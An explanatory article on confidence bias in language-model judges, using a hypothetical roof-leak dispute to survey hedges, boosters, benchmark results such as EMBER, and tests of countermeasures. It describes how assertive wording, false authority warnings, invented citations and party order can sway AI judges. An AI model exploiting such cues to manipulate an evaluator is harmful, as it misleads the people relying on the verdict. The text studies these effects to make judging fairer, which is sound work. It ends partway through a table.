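# Neutralizing Expressions of Certainty Before a Language Model Judges a Dispute

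## Epistemic markers and language-model judges

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can assess text as well as write it. A model acts as a judge when it grades an answer or chooses between two texts. Most of these judges grade the output of other models, but some work on disputes between people. For example, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator issuing the award.

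People in a dispute usually add phrases such as "clearly", "I believe" or "the inspector told me" to their claims. These are epistemic markers, words or phrases that show how certain a speaker is of a claim or what the claim rests on. They become a problem when a judge gives weight to them instead of the evidence, as the judges did in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). This problem, called confidence bias, is a change in the verdict that markers cause when the claims, the evidence and the markers' own reliability give no reason for it.

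In a hypothetical dispute over a leaking roof, the contractor writes, "The storm unquestionably caused the leak." The homeowner writes, "I think the flashing was loose; the inspector's photograph seems to show a gap." (Flashing is the metal strip that keeps water out of a roof joint.) Three exhibits accompany these submissions. The photograph and an email from the inspector bear on the state of the flashing, and a weather record bears on whether a storm could have driven water in. The contractor sounds surer, but "unquestionably" adds nothing that anyone can check, and only the homeowner points to an exhibit.

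### Hedges, boosters, evidentials and bare assertions

In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), the applied linguist Ken Hyland defines a hedge as an expression that signals either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. His simplest example is a scientist who writes "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y".

The second half of the definition matters for disputes because it means that a writer who is quite sure may still hedge. Hyland gives three reasons why academics do this: to state a claim no more strongly than the evidence allows, to limit the damage if the claim turns out wrong, and to show respect for readers who may disagree. Any of these could explain the homeowner's "I think". The homeowner may have real doubts, may want to guard against correction by someone who knows roofs, or may simply be polite to a contractor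 who still has work to finish. Hyland warns that it is hazardous to assign one function to a given form.

In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland writes that boosters (words such as "definitely", "sure" and "prove") let writers express certainty and leave less room for other views. The contractor's "unquestionably" is a booster. In 240 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per thousand words, so caution is the normal register in that kind of writing.

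How much hedging is normal depends on who is writing. In a smaller count of 56 articles, Hyland found 20.0 hedges per thousand words in marketing and 18.5 in philosophy, but only 8.2 in electrical engineering. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, attributes such differences to the conventions of each scholarly community. An engineer's plain sentence and a philosopher's hedged one may therefore express about the same confidence. Hyland counted hedges only in journal articles, but builders and their customers may well differ in the same way in letters of complaint.

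An evidential names the source of a claim, as in "the inspector told me the flashing was loose". (Hyland uses "evidentiality" differently, to mean the writer's commitment to the reliability of a claim.) In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) sorted fifty such expressions to test their effect on language models. They point out that an evidential can weaken a claim, as "I heard" usually does, or strengthen it, as "according to the inspector's email" usually does. They also separate evidentials that cite a source, such as "Wikipedia says", from vague ones such as "they said". This matters in a dispute because a judge can compare a claim with the inspector's email but can do very little with "they said".

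Zhou and colleagues add factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", which are easy to overlook. A speaker who uses one takes a claim's truth for granted instead of asserting it. A contractor who replies "I didn't realize the flashing was loose" has conceded that it was loose without stating it directly.

The last form is the bare assertion, a claim with no marker, such as "the flashing was loose". It does not sound neutral, although experiments on judges often treat it as the neutral condition. Hyland observes that textbooks convey greater certainty because they leave out many of the qualifications found in research articles. If somebody deletes "unquestionably" from the contractor's sentence, the remaining claim, "the storm caused the leak", still sounds surer than "I think the flashing was loose".

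Bare assertions may also be more common in text that a chatbot drafted. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. The students used 21.25 hedges and 9.88 boosters per thousand words, compared with 7.46 and 3.05 for GPT-4. Newer models may write differently, and the study did not ask GPT-4 to argue a legal claim. Still, a party who has a chatbot draft a submission could unintentionally change how certain it sounds.

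Computer scientists often call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners", and linguists disagree about individual words. Zhou and colleagues class "I think" and "I believe" as weakeners, and Hyland's 2005 article gives "I believe" as an example of hedging, but Jiang and Hyland's tables list "think" and "believe" as boosters. Both readings are possible. "I believe in this design" declares commitment, whereas the homeowner's "I think the flashing was loose" stops short of that and so counts as a hedge. *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, concludes that an expression becomes a hedge only through its context, and that no complete list of hedges is possible.

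### Words that look like markers but carry content

That conclusion complicates automatic removal of epistemic markers, because the same word can be a marker in one sentence and part of the claim in another. In "The flashing may have been loose," the word "may" expresses uncertainty, but in "The tenant may terminate" it grants a right, and a program that deleted it as a hedge would change the meaning of the sentence.

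| Word | As a marker | As content |
|---|---|---|
| may | The flashing may have been loose. | The tenant may terminate on 30 days' notice. |
| must | The water must have come in at the joint. | The contractor must repair leaks within 14 days. |
| certain | I am certain the storm did it. | Certain tiles were missing. |

Linguists call the sense in the middle column epistemic and the permissions and duties in the right-hand column root senses. Root senses also include ability, but "certain tiles" is just a different use of the adjective. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for mostly written American English in which "may" is epistemic in 83% of uses and root in 17%, while "must" is root in 84%. A rule that treated every "may" as a hedge would be wrong about one time in six in ordinary prose.

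Treating "may" as a hedge would be wrong far more often in a contract. For *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked the words that create rights and duties in 23 leases, and "may" was the most frequent word for granting permission. The list also includes phrases that a careless reader could mistake for boosters, such as "represents and warrants", which sounds insistent but can create an obligation in a lease. Softening "the contractor warrants that the flashing is watertight" to "the contractor states that the flashing is watertight" could remove the promise the homeowner relies on.

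Context usually settles which sense a writer intends, and language models can use it. Başar and colleagues checked whether a model's internal representation of "may" or "must" in a sentence was closer to the average for the epistemic sense or for the root sense. With isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they tested, identified only 27% of the root uses of "may" and 19% of the epistemic uses of "must". On a different set of sentences, where a preceding sentence made the meaning plain, it identified 90% and 93%. Pythia is older and smaller than current judges, which probably do better. Whatever the model, though, a program that handles one sentence at a time discards the most useful information. Jiang and Hyland checked every hit from their word list by hand and removed the permissive uses of "may".

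Hyland and others count "about" before a number as a hedge, since it makes the figure less exact. But the survey *Hedging* reports a distinction that Prince, Frader and Bosk drew in a 1982 study of how physicians talk to one another. Approximators change what the speaker claims, as in "his feet were sort of blue". Shields change only how committed the speaker is to the claim, as in "I think his feet were blue". In "About 40 litres came through the ceiling", "about" is an approximator. If the bucket held 38 litres, "about 40 litres" is true and "exactly 40 litres" is false. Anyone who neutralizes the submission should therefore leave "about" in place, because it is part of the claim.

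### How a language model judges

A language-model judge works from a prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) lists the usual parts: the question, one or more candidate texts, the criteria, and optional context such as a reference answer, meaning an answer already accepted as correct. Because the criteria are in the prompt, the same model can mark an essay or assess a roofing dispute. But its output can vary with the wording of the prompt, the order of the texts and the randomness with which the model generates words.

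In pointwise judging, the model scores one text alone. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the model to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". In the leak dispute, the judge would score the contractor's submission, then the homeowner's in a separate run, and the party with the higher score would win. Because one number covers all three qualities, the homeowner might lose a point for clarity by writing "seems to show a gap", even if that is the more accurate description of a blurred photograph.

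In pairwise judging both texts stand in the same prompt and the model picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function:

f(i, r_m, r_n) = s, where s is either m or n

Here i is the instruction, r_m and r_n are the two texts, and s is the winner. For the leak, i would contain the exhibits and the question of what caused it. To test for confidence bias, we can replace r_m with a version that differs only in its markers. If those markers carry no reliable information, s should stay the same.

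In pairwise judging, the order of the texts can affect the choice. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order changed 32.0% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Researchers therefore commonly run each pair in both orders and average the results, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. Otherwise, an apparent preference for the confident party might only be a preference for the party presented first.

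Judges also differ in what they return. Some give a verdict ("correct", or "the homeowner") and others a score, and either may come with a written explanation. Scores can be converted into verdicts, but the conversion hides small effects. If boosters raise the contractor's score from 6 to 7 while the homeowner has 8, the verdict doesn't change, so a count of changed verdicts shows no bias, even though the same one-point increase would decide a closer case.

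A reference answer makes judging easier for a language model. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored texts from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring text of each pair matched the human preference 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one. A model judging a dispute has no reference answer, because the parties would not need a judge if someone already knew what caused the leak.

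This affects how far the existing experiments carry over. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* covers both situations. In 2,000 question-answering items, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one response, and rules the response correct or incorrect. In another 823 items, it sees an instruction and two responses, with no reference, and chooses between them. In one of these, about converting five seconds to milliseconds, the right response includes the phrase "very confidently" and the wrong one ends with an admission of uncertainty. The format without a reference is closer to the leak, but a competent judge can do the conversion unaided, whereas it cannot work out from general knowledge whether a particular piece of flashing was loose.

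The judge needs the exhibits for that, but access to evidence does not guarantee that its verdict will follow the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges that use software tools to gather their own evidence. In one case, two judges both confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly to a new system, but one of them had also received a false warning from a supposed expert and still failed the work. The warning relied on a claim of authority rather than a booster, so the case is only indirect evidence about tone. But it suggests that attaching a photograph to the file will not by itself cancel the effect of the words around it.

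### Four countermeasures and two questions

Four measures might keep a word like "unquestionably" from deciding the case. The first is to rewrite both submissions in a marker-neutral form, meant to keep their claims and evidence while giving both parties the same level of expressed certainty. The second, a disregard instruction, leaves the submissions unchanged and tells the judge not to let tone or expressed certainty affect the verdict. The third, an evidence-anchored rubric, requires every score to rest on a cited passage or exhibit that someone can check, such as the alleged gap in the photograph. The fourth is to use accountable probabilities, where each party states the probability that its claim is true and faces a consequence if that number proves badly wrong.

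Each measure raises two questions, how much confidence bias it removes and how much information loss it causes. To test for bias in the leak dispute, a tester could give the homeowner "unquestionably" and the contractor "I think", leave the exhibits alone, and see whether the verdict changes less often with the measure than without it. Information loss means the judge becomes less able to reach the correct verdict because the measure removed or ignored something relevant. Suppose the homeowner wrote "I think" because nobody had been up to look at the flashing since the storm. An arbitrator would want to know that, and a rewrite that deleted the phrase would hide it.

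## Confidence bias and its measured size

Confidence bias is a causal effect, so measuring it requires an experiment that holds the claims and evidence fixed and changes only the markers of certainty, such as by swapping "unquestionably" and "I think" in the leak dispute, as suggested earlier. If the verdict keeps following the markers over repeated runs, they caused the difference. Counting how often confident parties win cannot show this, because people with good evidence tend to sound sure and might win more often for that reason.

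Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, give a general definition that covers this case. A judge is distracted by a feature f when

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f)

Here x is the task, p is the criterion the judge should apply, y is the original text, y_f is the same text with the feature added, and R is the judge's evaluation. The condition p(y) = p(y_f) means both texts are equally good by the criterion. For confidence bias, f is a set of markers and the criterion is how well the evidence supports the claim. The condition fails when a marker carries information, as the homeowner's "I think" would if nobody had looked at the flashing since the storm.

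### Accuracy change and verdict switch rate

Two measures summarize the effect over many cases. Accuracy change is the judge's accuracy with the markers minus its accuracy without them. The verdict switch rate is the percentage of verdicts that differ between the two conditions, in either direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* defines it as a sum:

verdict switch rate = C2I + I2C

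C2I is the percentage of verdicts that change from correct to incorrect when the markers are added, and I2C is the percentage that change from incorrect to correct. Accuracy change equals I2C minus C2I, so switches in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, when both texts in a pair contained hedges, the small model Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because 12.0% of verdicts became correct and 10.1% became incorrect.

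A rise in accuracy can be a symptom of bias. If a judge rejects hedged answers regardless of content, its accuracy falls on correct answers and rises on incorrect ones. Llama-3-8B recognized only 46.8% of GPT-4's incorrect answers as incorrect when they had no markers, but 87.2% when they had hedges. It also rejected far more of the correct answers when they were hedged, so it had not become better at spotting errors. Evaluations therefore need to report results for correct and incorrect answers separately.

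### The penalty for hedges in EMBER

Those figures come from EMBER, the benchmark that *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced in 2024. Its creators took the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models produced most often, used GPT-4o to add them to existing answers, and had people correct the results. The question-answering items use answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, each in bare, boosted and hedged versions. The instruction-following items pair a correct text with an incorrect one. Each text can be bare, boosted or hedged, and the benchmark includes all nine combinations.

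The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each of the five judges accepted as correct when given a reference answer.

| Judge | Bare | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Most judges treated bare answers best, boosted answers slightly worse and hedged answers worst, though GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than bare ones. More capable models were generally less sensitive to markers. The larger Llama model lost only 3.0 points to hedges, while the smaller one lost 47.2. GPT-4o was an exception, losing 19.0 points even though it was one of the strongest models of its day. The loss also depended on the source of the answers, and GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on correct answers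 from the Bing chatbot. All five judges are now old, so these numbers are best treated as historical.

The pairs show the same order. When neither text had a hedge or a booster, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. This fell to 88.3% when only the correct text had a hedge, and to 90.9% when only the correct text had a booster. For Llama-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 67.4%. Boosters therefore did not help the texts that contained them. If a judge in the leak dispute behaved this way, the contractor would do better to delete "unquestionably" and write "the storm caused the leak".

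A further experiment used pairs in which one, both or neither of the texts could be correct. Llama-3-70B preferred the output of a stronger GPT model to that of a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's output, that rate fell by 35.8 points to 22.8%. In the pairs with exactly one correct text, the same judge's drop had been 16.5 points. The two sets of texts differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that hedges influence the judge more when correctness does not settle the choice.

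Human annotators were almost unaffected. Nine of them, three for each version, marked 100 of the question-answering items and were right 87.3% of the time on bare answers, 87.3% on boosted ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. But they had the reference answers and only needed to check whether two answers matched, so this result is weak evidence about human arbitrators, who have no reference answers.

Presentation can sway people who don't know the correct answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One side's speeches might contain extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an attempt to anchor the reader on an early impression. These manipulations shifted decisions toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence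 interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers did not test hedges or boosters, and they kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one language model. The study therefore doesn't measure confidence bias in people, but it is a reason not to assume that the bias is zero.

### The 2026 reassessment

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, set out to extend EMBER's finding to other languages but ended up revising it. In an 80-item pilot, their judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. They inspected the errors and found that some hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, and that the judge could plausibly have misread them. They then fixed the sentence templates and built a new set of 5,120 items from 320 questions, covering English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

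The penalty for hedging disappeared in pointwise judging. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors on the whole set came from a question whose supposedly wrong answer was "Luna" instead of "Moon".

In pairwise judging, the judge still preferred assertive answers. When both answers were correct and differed only in style, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and declared a tie in the other four. It declared ties far more often when both answers were wrong, in 1,134 of 1,280 pairs. But when a correct hedged answer faced a wrong assertive one, it chose the wrong answer in only 2 of 1,280 pairs. Datta and Baitalik conclude that the judge uses assertiveness as a tie-breaker after comparing the answers for correctness.

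Their "assertive" answers are mostly bare assertions in this terminology. The templates state the answer directly, while the hedged versions begin with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The result therefore matches EMBER's finding that a bare answer beats a hedged one in a direct comparison, but it does not show whether adding "unquestionably" would increase the advantage.

The disagreement over pointwise judging may come partly from the choice of hedges. One of EMBER's hedged answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which is much stronger than "I think" and which a judge could take as a refusal to commit. The two studies also used different judges, so it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-4o's 19-point loss would have remained with milder wording.

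The gap between pairwise and pointwise judging appears in more than one model. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses, had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive style, and asked four Llama and Qwen judges to decide again. On average, the rewrite reversed 35.5% of pairwise preferences but only 9.0% of preferences inferred from separate scores. The rewriting model may have changed more than tone, which may explain some of the reversals. In a second data set, the judges were supposed to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair followed all of them. Separate scores were equal for 85% to 93% of these pairs, while direct comparison produced ties in only 2% to 7%. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a similar test, in which making one candidate more assertive shifted the outcome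 toward it by about 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary prompts.

### What a missing reference answer changes

Tone may sway a judge more often than the two reversals in 1,280 pairs suggest, because GPT-4o-mini had the right answer in its prompt for those pairs. It could eliminate a wrong answer by comparing it with the reference, and style mattered only when that comparison favored neither answer. The judge of the leak dispute has no reference answer and may find both explanations plausible. The contractor and the homeowner cannot both be right about the main cause, but the judge may be about as undecided as if they were. If a preference for bare assertions breaks ties, it could decide the case.

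This is an inference, and Datta and Baitalik are cautious about extending their result. They tested one judge with one prompt on short factual questions, where a direct answer also looks more like the reference answer, which may explain some of the preference. A dispute has no reference answer, so that cause would disappear, along with the safeguard that kept wrong answers from winning.

Other evidence supports the idea that close cases are more vulnerable. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation, which shows how close each decision was. They added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers, such as a claim that most people preferred one of them. In most of their tests, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of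 those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a reversal.

The two exceptions were emotional rewrites and invented citations attached to the better answer, which also reversed verdicts that the models had been confident about. Emotional tone differs from expressed certainty, but it is a matter of wording, so a strong case may not completely protect a party from the effects of wording. Lukassen and colleagues add that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

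### Confident and hedged versions of the same research paper

Peer review is closer to a dispute in one respect, because nobody can give the judge a reference answer for a paper's quality. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them and rejected half. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once to express high confidence and once to express low confidence. It was instructed to preserve the content, and automated checks suggested that it largely did.

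Six language models then judged the papers pointwise, reading one version at a time and giving it an overall rating from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance. In the table, the first two columns of figures show how often one version received a higher rating than the other, and the last two show how often a reviewer accepted only one version.

| Reviewer | Confident rated higher | Hedged rated higher | Only confident accepted | Only hedged accepted |
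|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers favored the confident versions, by ratios ranging from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The changes in rating were usually small. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average fell from 4.6 to 4.2, and 54% of papers received the same rating in both versions. But its ratings were close to the acceptance threshold, so small changes often altered the outcome. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rated almost every paper well above the threshold, so their clear preference for confident writing changed almost no decisions.

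Some of the changed decisions are due to chance, because a reviewer may rate the same paper differently on another run. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also made versions of each paper with features of native or non-native English, which give a rough estimate of how often decisions change by chance. None of the six reviewers significantly favored either version overall. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version for 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version for 8.5%. The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash were 11.1% and 10.9%. By this standard, much of the change in Gemini's decisions is noise, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's split of 21.0% to 2.8% is far too uneven to be explained by chance.

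#### Hedges, boosters and the original papers

The two versions differed in both hedges and boosters. To separate their effects, the researchers edited the rewritten papers again and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rate them. Raising the number of hedges in the confident versions from 0.7 to 7.0 per thousand words lowered all three models' ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the version without the added hedges for 39% of papers and the version with them for 6%. Removing boosters from the confident versions significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings, and by less than adding hedges did.

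All three reviewers also gave lower ratings when boosters were added to the hedged versions. Simple rules and word lists produced these edits, so the mixture of hedges and boosters may have read awkwardly. Still, the result fits EMBER, where boosters also did slightly more harm than good. In both studies, the bias is mainly a penalty for hedging and much less a reward for emphatic words. For the leak dispute, this suggests that the homeowner's "I think" would bias the verdict more than the contractor's "unquestionably".

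Ratings of the original papers are consistent with this. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. The comparison is uneven because the originals had little hedging to remove. They had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, compared with 13.6 in the hedged versions and 0.8 in the confident versions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of heavy hedging better than that of slight hedging.

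#### Higher scores for unchanged evidence

The reviewers also gave separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Confident writing raised the first three scores from all six reviewers and the clarity score from three. It might reasonably improve clarity, but the instructions defined "evidence" by asking whether the experiments convincingly supported the claims, and the experiments were the same in both versions. By contrast, native-sounding English raised the clarity score from four reviewers and left the other scores largely unchanged.

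The peer-review result shows that a score's label does not prevent tone from influencing it, so a separate score for evidence is not a reliable safeguard in disputes. A judge could give the contractor 4 out of 5 for evidence and the homeowner 3, and the scores would appear to rest on the photograph and the weather record even if tone had affected them.

Shortening the instructions did not remove the bias. On 126 of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident versions by 9.0 to 1 under the standard prompt, 8.8 to 1 after the researchers removed the explanation of the criteria and the rating scale, and 7.4 to 1 after they also removed the request for fair and substantive feedback. None of these prompts mentioned tone, so the results show only that the bias does not depend on one particular wording of the task.

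Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident writing, but its ratings of the original papers were also the closest to those of human reviewers. They were closer than one human reviewer's ratings were to the average of the others. Choosing a judge by its agreement with human decisions could therefore mean choosing the one most affected by hedges.

Pointwise judging almost eliminated the bias in Datta and Baitalik's study but not in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the first study's judge checked short answers against a reference answer, which leaves much less to opinion than rating a paper, as the second study's judge did. The studies also differed in their models, text length and amount of hedging, so the comparison does not prove this explanation. A leak dispute has no reference answer either, but it does have an opponent who can respond,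 which neither study tested.

### The crossed test

A test of a countermeasure has to show whether the judge has stopped reacting to markers of certainty or has started to favor the side that sounds less sure. Many experiments cannot show the difference. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote the answers to 500 factual questions so that every false answer sounded certain and every true answer sounded unsure. Under an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 99.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 92.4% and Gemma 4 92.8%.

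These figures may mean that confident wording hardly affects current judges, but they don't establish it, because a judge that always chose the hedged answer without reading the question would score 100%. A countermeasure that made a judge suspicious of confident parties would also raise the score, even if it made the judge less fair by penalizing parties in real disputes who had good reason to be certain.

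A crossed test avoids this problem by varying truth and markers independently. The true claim appears both hedged and boosted, and so does the false one. Two of the resulting pairings reveal the most:

| Judge | True claim hedged, false claim boosted | True claim boosted, false claim hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | Correct | Correct |
| Always favors boosters | Incorrect | Correct |
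| Always favors hedges | Correct | Incorrect |

The experiment by Yin and colleagues covers only the case where a judge that follows the evidence and a judge that favors hedges get the same result. EMBER also covers the case where their results differ. Llama-3-8B was right in 52.2% of pairs when the correct text had the hedge and the incorrect one had the booster, and in 89.4% when the markers were swapped. The gap of 37.2 points measures how much the judge's accuracy depended on which side sounded sure. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90.3% and 94.8%, a gap of 4.5 points.

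The average of the two accuracies matters as well as the gap. A countermeasure that made the judge decide at random would reduce the gap to zero, but accuracy would be about 50% in both columns. A good countermeasure narrows the gap without lowering the average. A crossed test gives both figures, so it can measure the reduction in bias and the loss of information together. Pairs with the same markers on both sides are also useful, because they show how accurate the judge is when neither party sounds surer.

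Lukassen and colleagues show what a one-sided test can conceal. The models they tested distrusted answers with invented citations. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, which looks like good judgment, but fell to 41% when it was on the better answer. The paper concludes that testers should put a cue where it can lower accuracy, or on each answer in turn. Liu and colleagues took the second approach with human participants, giving each rhetorical device sometimes to the side that accused the real culprit and sometimes to the side that accused an innocent suspect.

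A crossed test of the leak dispute would need cases with a known cause. A tester could write a file in which the flashing really was loose, with exhibits that support this but leave some doubt, and then swap the parties' markers. A second file, in which the storm caused the leak, would show whether the judge favors homeowners regardless of the cause. When the cause is unknown, as it often is in real disputes, swapping the markers can still show that the verdict depends on them, but not which verdict was right.

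### Party order and the noise floor

Verdicts can also change when the markers stay the same. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), 20 judge configurations decided 15 difficult appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the courts. Each judge read a summary of the facts and an argument for each side, which other language models had written. This setup is closer to a real dispute than any of the experiments on hedges and boosters.

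Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments without changing the law, the facts or the parties' confidence. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and highest for GPT-5-nano at its minimal reasoning setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16% to 18%.

Only eight of the 20 configurations consistently favored the first or the second party. GPT-5-nano chose the first party 51.3% of the time, yet reversing the order changed the winner in 57.8% of its trials. Checking only whether the first party won half the time would miss these changes, just as an accuracy change near zero can hide a high verdict switch rate.

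Some of this instability would occur even without a change of order. When Suttle and Lillis gave the judges the facts but no arguments, the judges returned their usual answer in 71% to 97% of runs. Almost all of them varied substantially more when the order was reversed. The comparison is imperfect because a judge's answers may vary more when it has two good arguments to consider than when it has none. Sending the full file twice in the same order would give a cleaner baseline.

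These unrelated changes form a noise floor, the share of verdicts that a tester should expect to change even if the markers have no effect. Suppose that swapping "I think" and "unquestionably" changes 20% of a judge's verdicts. If resubmitting an identical file changes 3%, most of the effect probably comes from the markers. If it changes 18%, there is little evidence of confidence bias, although the judge is inconsistent even when its input stays the same.

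Lukassen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure they call excess:

excess = verdicts changed by the cue − verdicts changed by plain repetition

Both terms are percentages of all verdicts. The result is close to zero for a judge that ignores the cue, even if its verdicts are erratic. It can slightly understate the bias, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the cue caused. By this measure, reversing the order of two chatbot answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for five language-model judges from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% for two from 2024. Newer judges therefore show little preference for one position on ordinary comparisons. This may not hold for divided appeals, where Suttle and Lillis found much more switching, although they tested different and mostly older models.

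For the leak dispute, a tester could run each file four times, with both assignments of markers in both party orders, and repeat some of the runs unchanged. The tester could then separate the effect of the markers from the effect of party order by comparing runs that differ in only one of them. If both changed at once, a verdict that flipped because the homeowner's submission came second could be mistaken for confidence bias. A countermeasure could then appear to fail or succeed because of party order rather than its effect on the wording.

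## What expressed certainty can tell a judge

Ignoring epistemic markers altogether would be the simplest way for a judge to avoid confidence bias, but the argument for doing so doesn't show that markers are useless to a judge. Its three premises are broadly correct. First, a marker doesn't change whether a claim is true. The storm either caused the leak or didn't, whatever the contractor writes. Second, anyone can easily add a word like "unquestionably". Third, people differ in style, so two parties with the same degree of belief may write "definitely" and "I think".

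### A Bayesian example

A marker of certainty can be evidence that a claim is true without making it true, just as a stain on the ceiling is evidence of a leak without causing it. This depends on whether the speaker attaches such markers more often to true claims than to false ones.

Suppose an honest speaker says "definitely" for 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and hedges the rest. Before reading the marker, the judge considers the claim as likely to be true as false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

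P(true | "definitely") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

P(true | hedge) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

A judge that accepts the "definitely" claims and rejects the hedged ones correctly judges 80% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, or 75% overall. Without the marker, it can only guess, and is right 50% of the time.

The gain is smaller when the exhibits already favor one side. If they make a claim 90% likely, a hedge lowers that to 72%, and the judge still accepts the claim. At these rates, a marker can change the verdict only when the exhibits leave the claim between about 27% and 78% likely. Markers are therefore most useful in close cases, which also seem to be where confidence bias does the most harm.

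The calculation also assumes that the marker gives the judge information that the exhibits don't. If the homeowner is sure about the flashing only because of the inspector's photograph, and the judge has the photograph too, a judge who gives weight to the homeowner's certainty counts the same evidence twice. A marker is more informative when it reflects something the judge cannot see, for example if the homeowner watched the water come in.

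How much a judge can learn from the word "definitely" depends on the speaker's habits. If the speaker says it about every claim, true or false, the probability that a claim is true stays at 50% and the judge learns nothing from it.

### An honest party against a strategic one

The parties to a dispute may differ in those habits. Suppose the homeowner uses "definitely" at the honest rates above, while the contractor always writes it, whether right or wrong. Exactly one of them is right, and the exhibits favor neither. A judge that trusts both equally sides with the party that sounds surer and picks at random when both write "definitely". The table compares this judge with two others.

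| Judge | Homeowner wins when right | Contractor wins when right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both parties' markers equally | 40% | 85% | 62.5% |
| Trusts only the homeowner's markers | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Ignores all markers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

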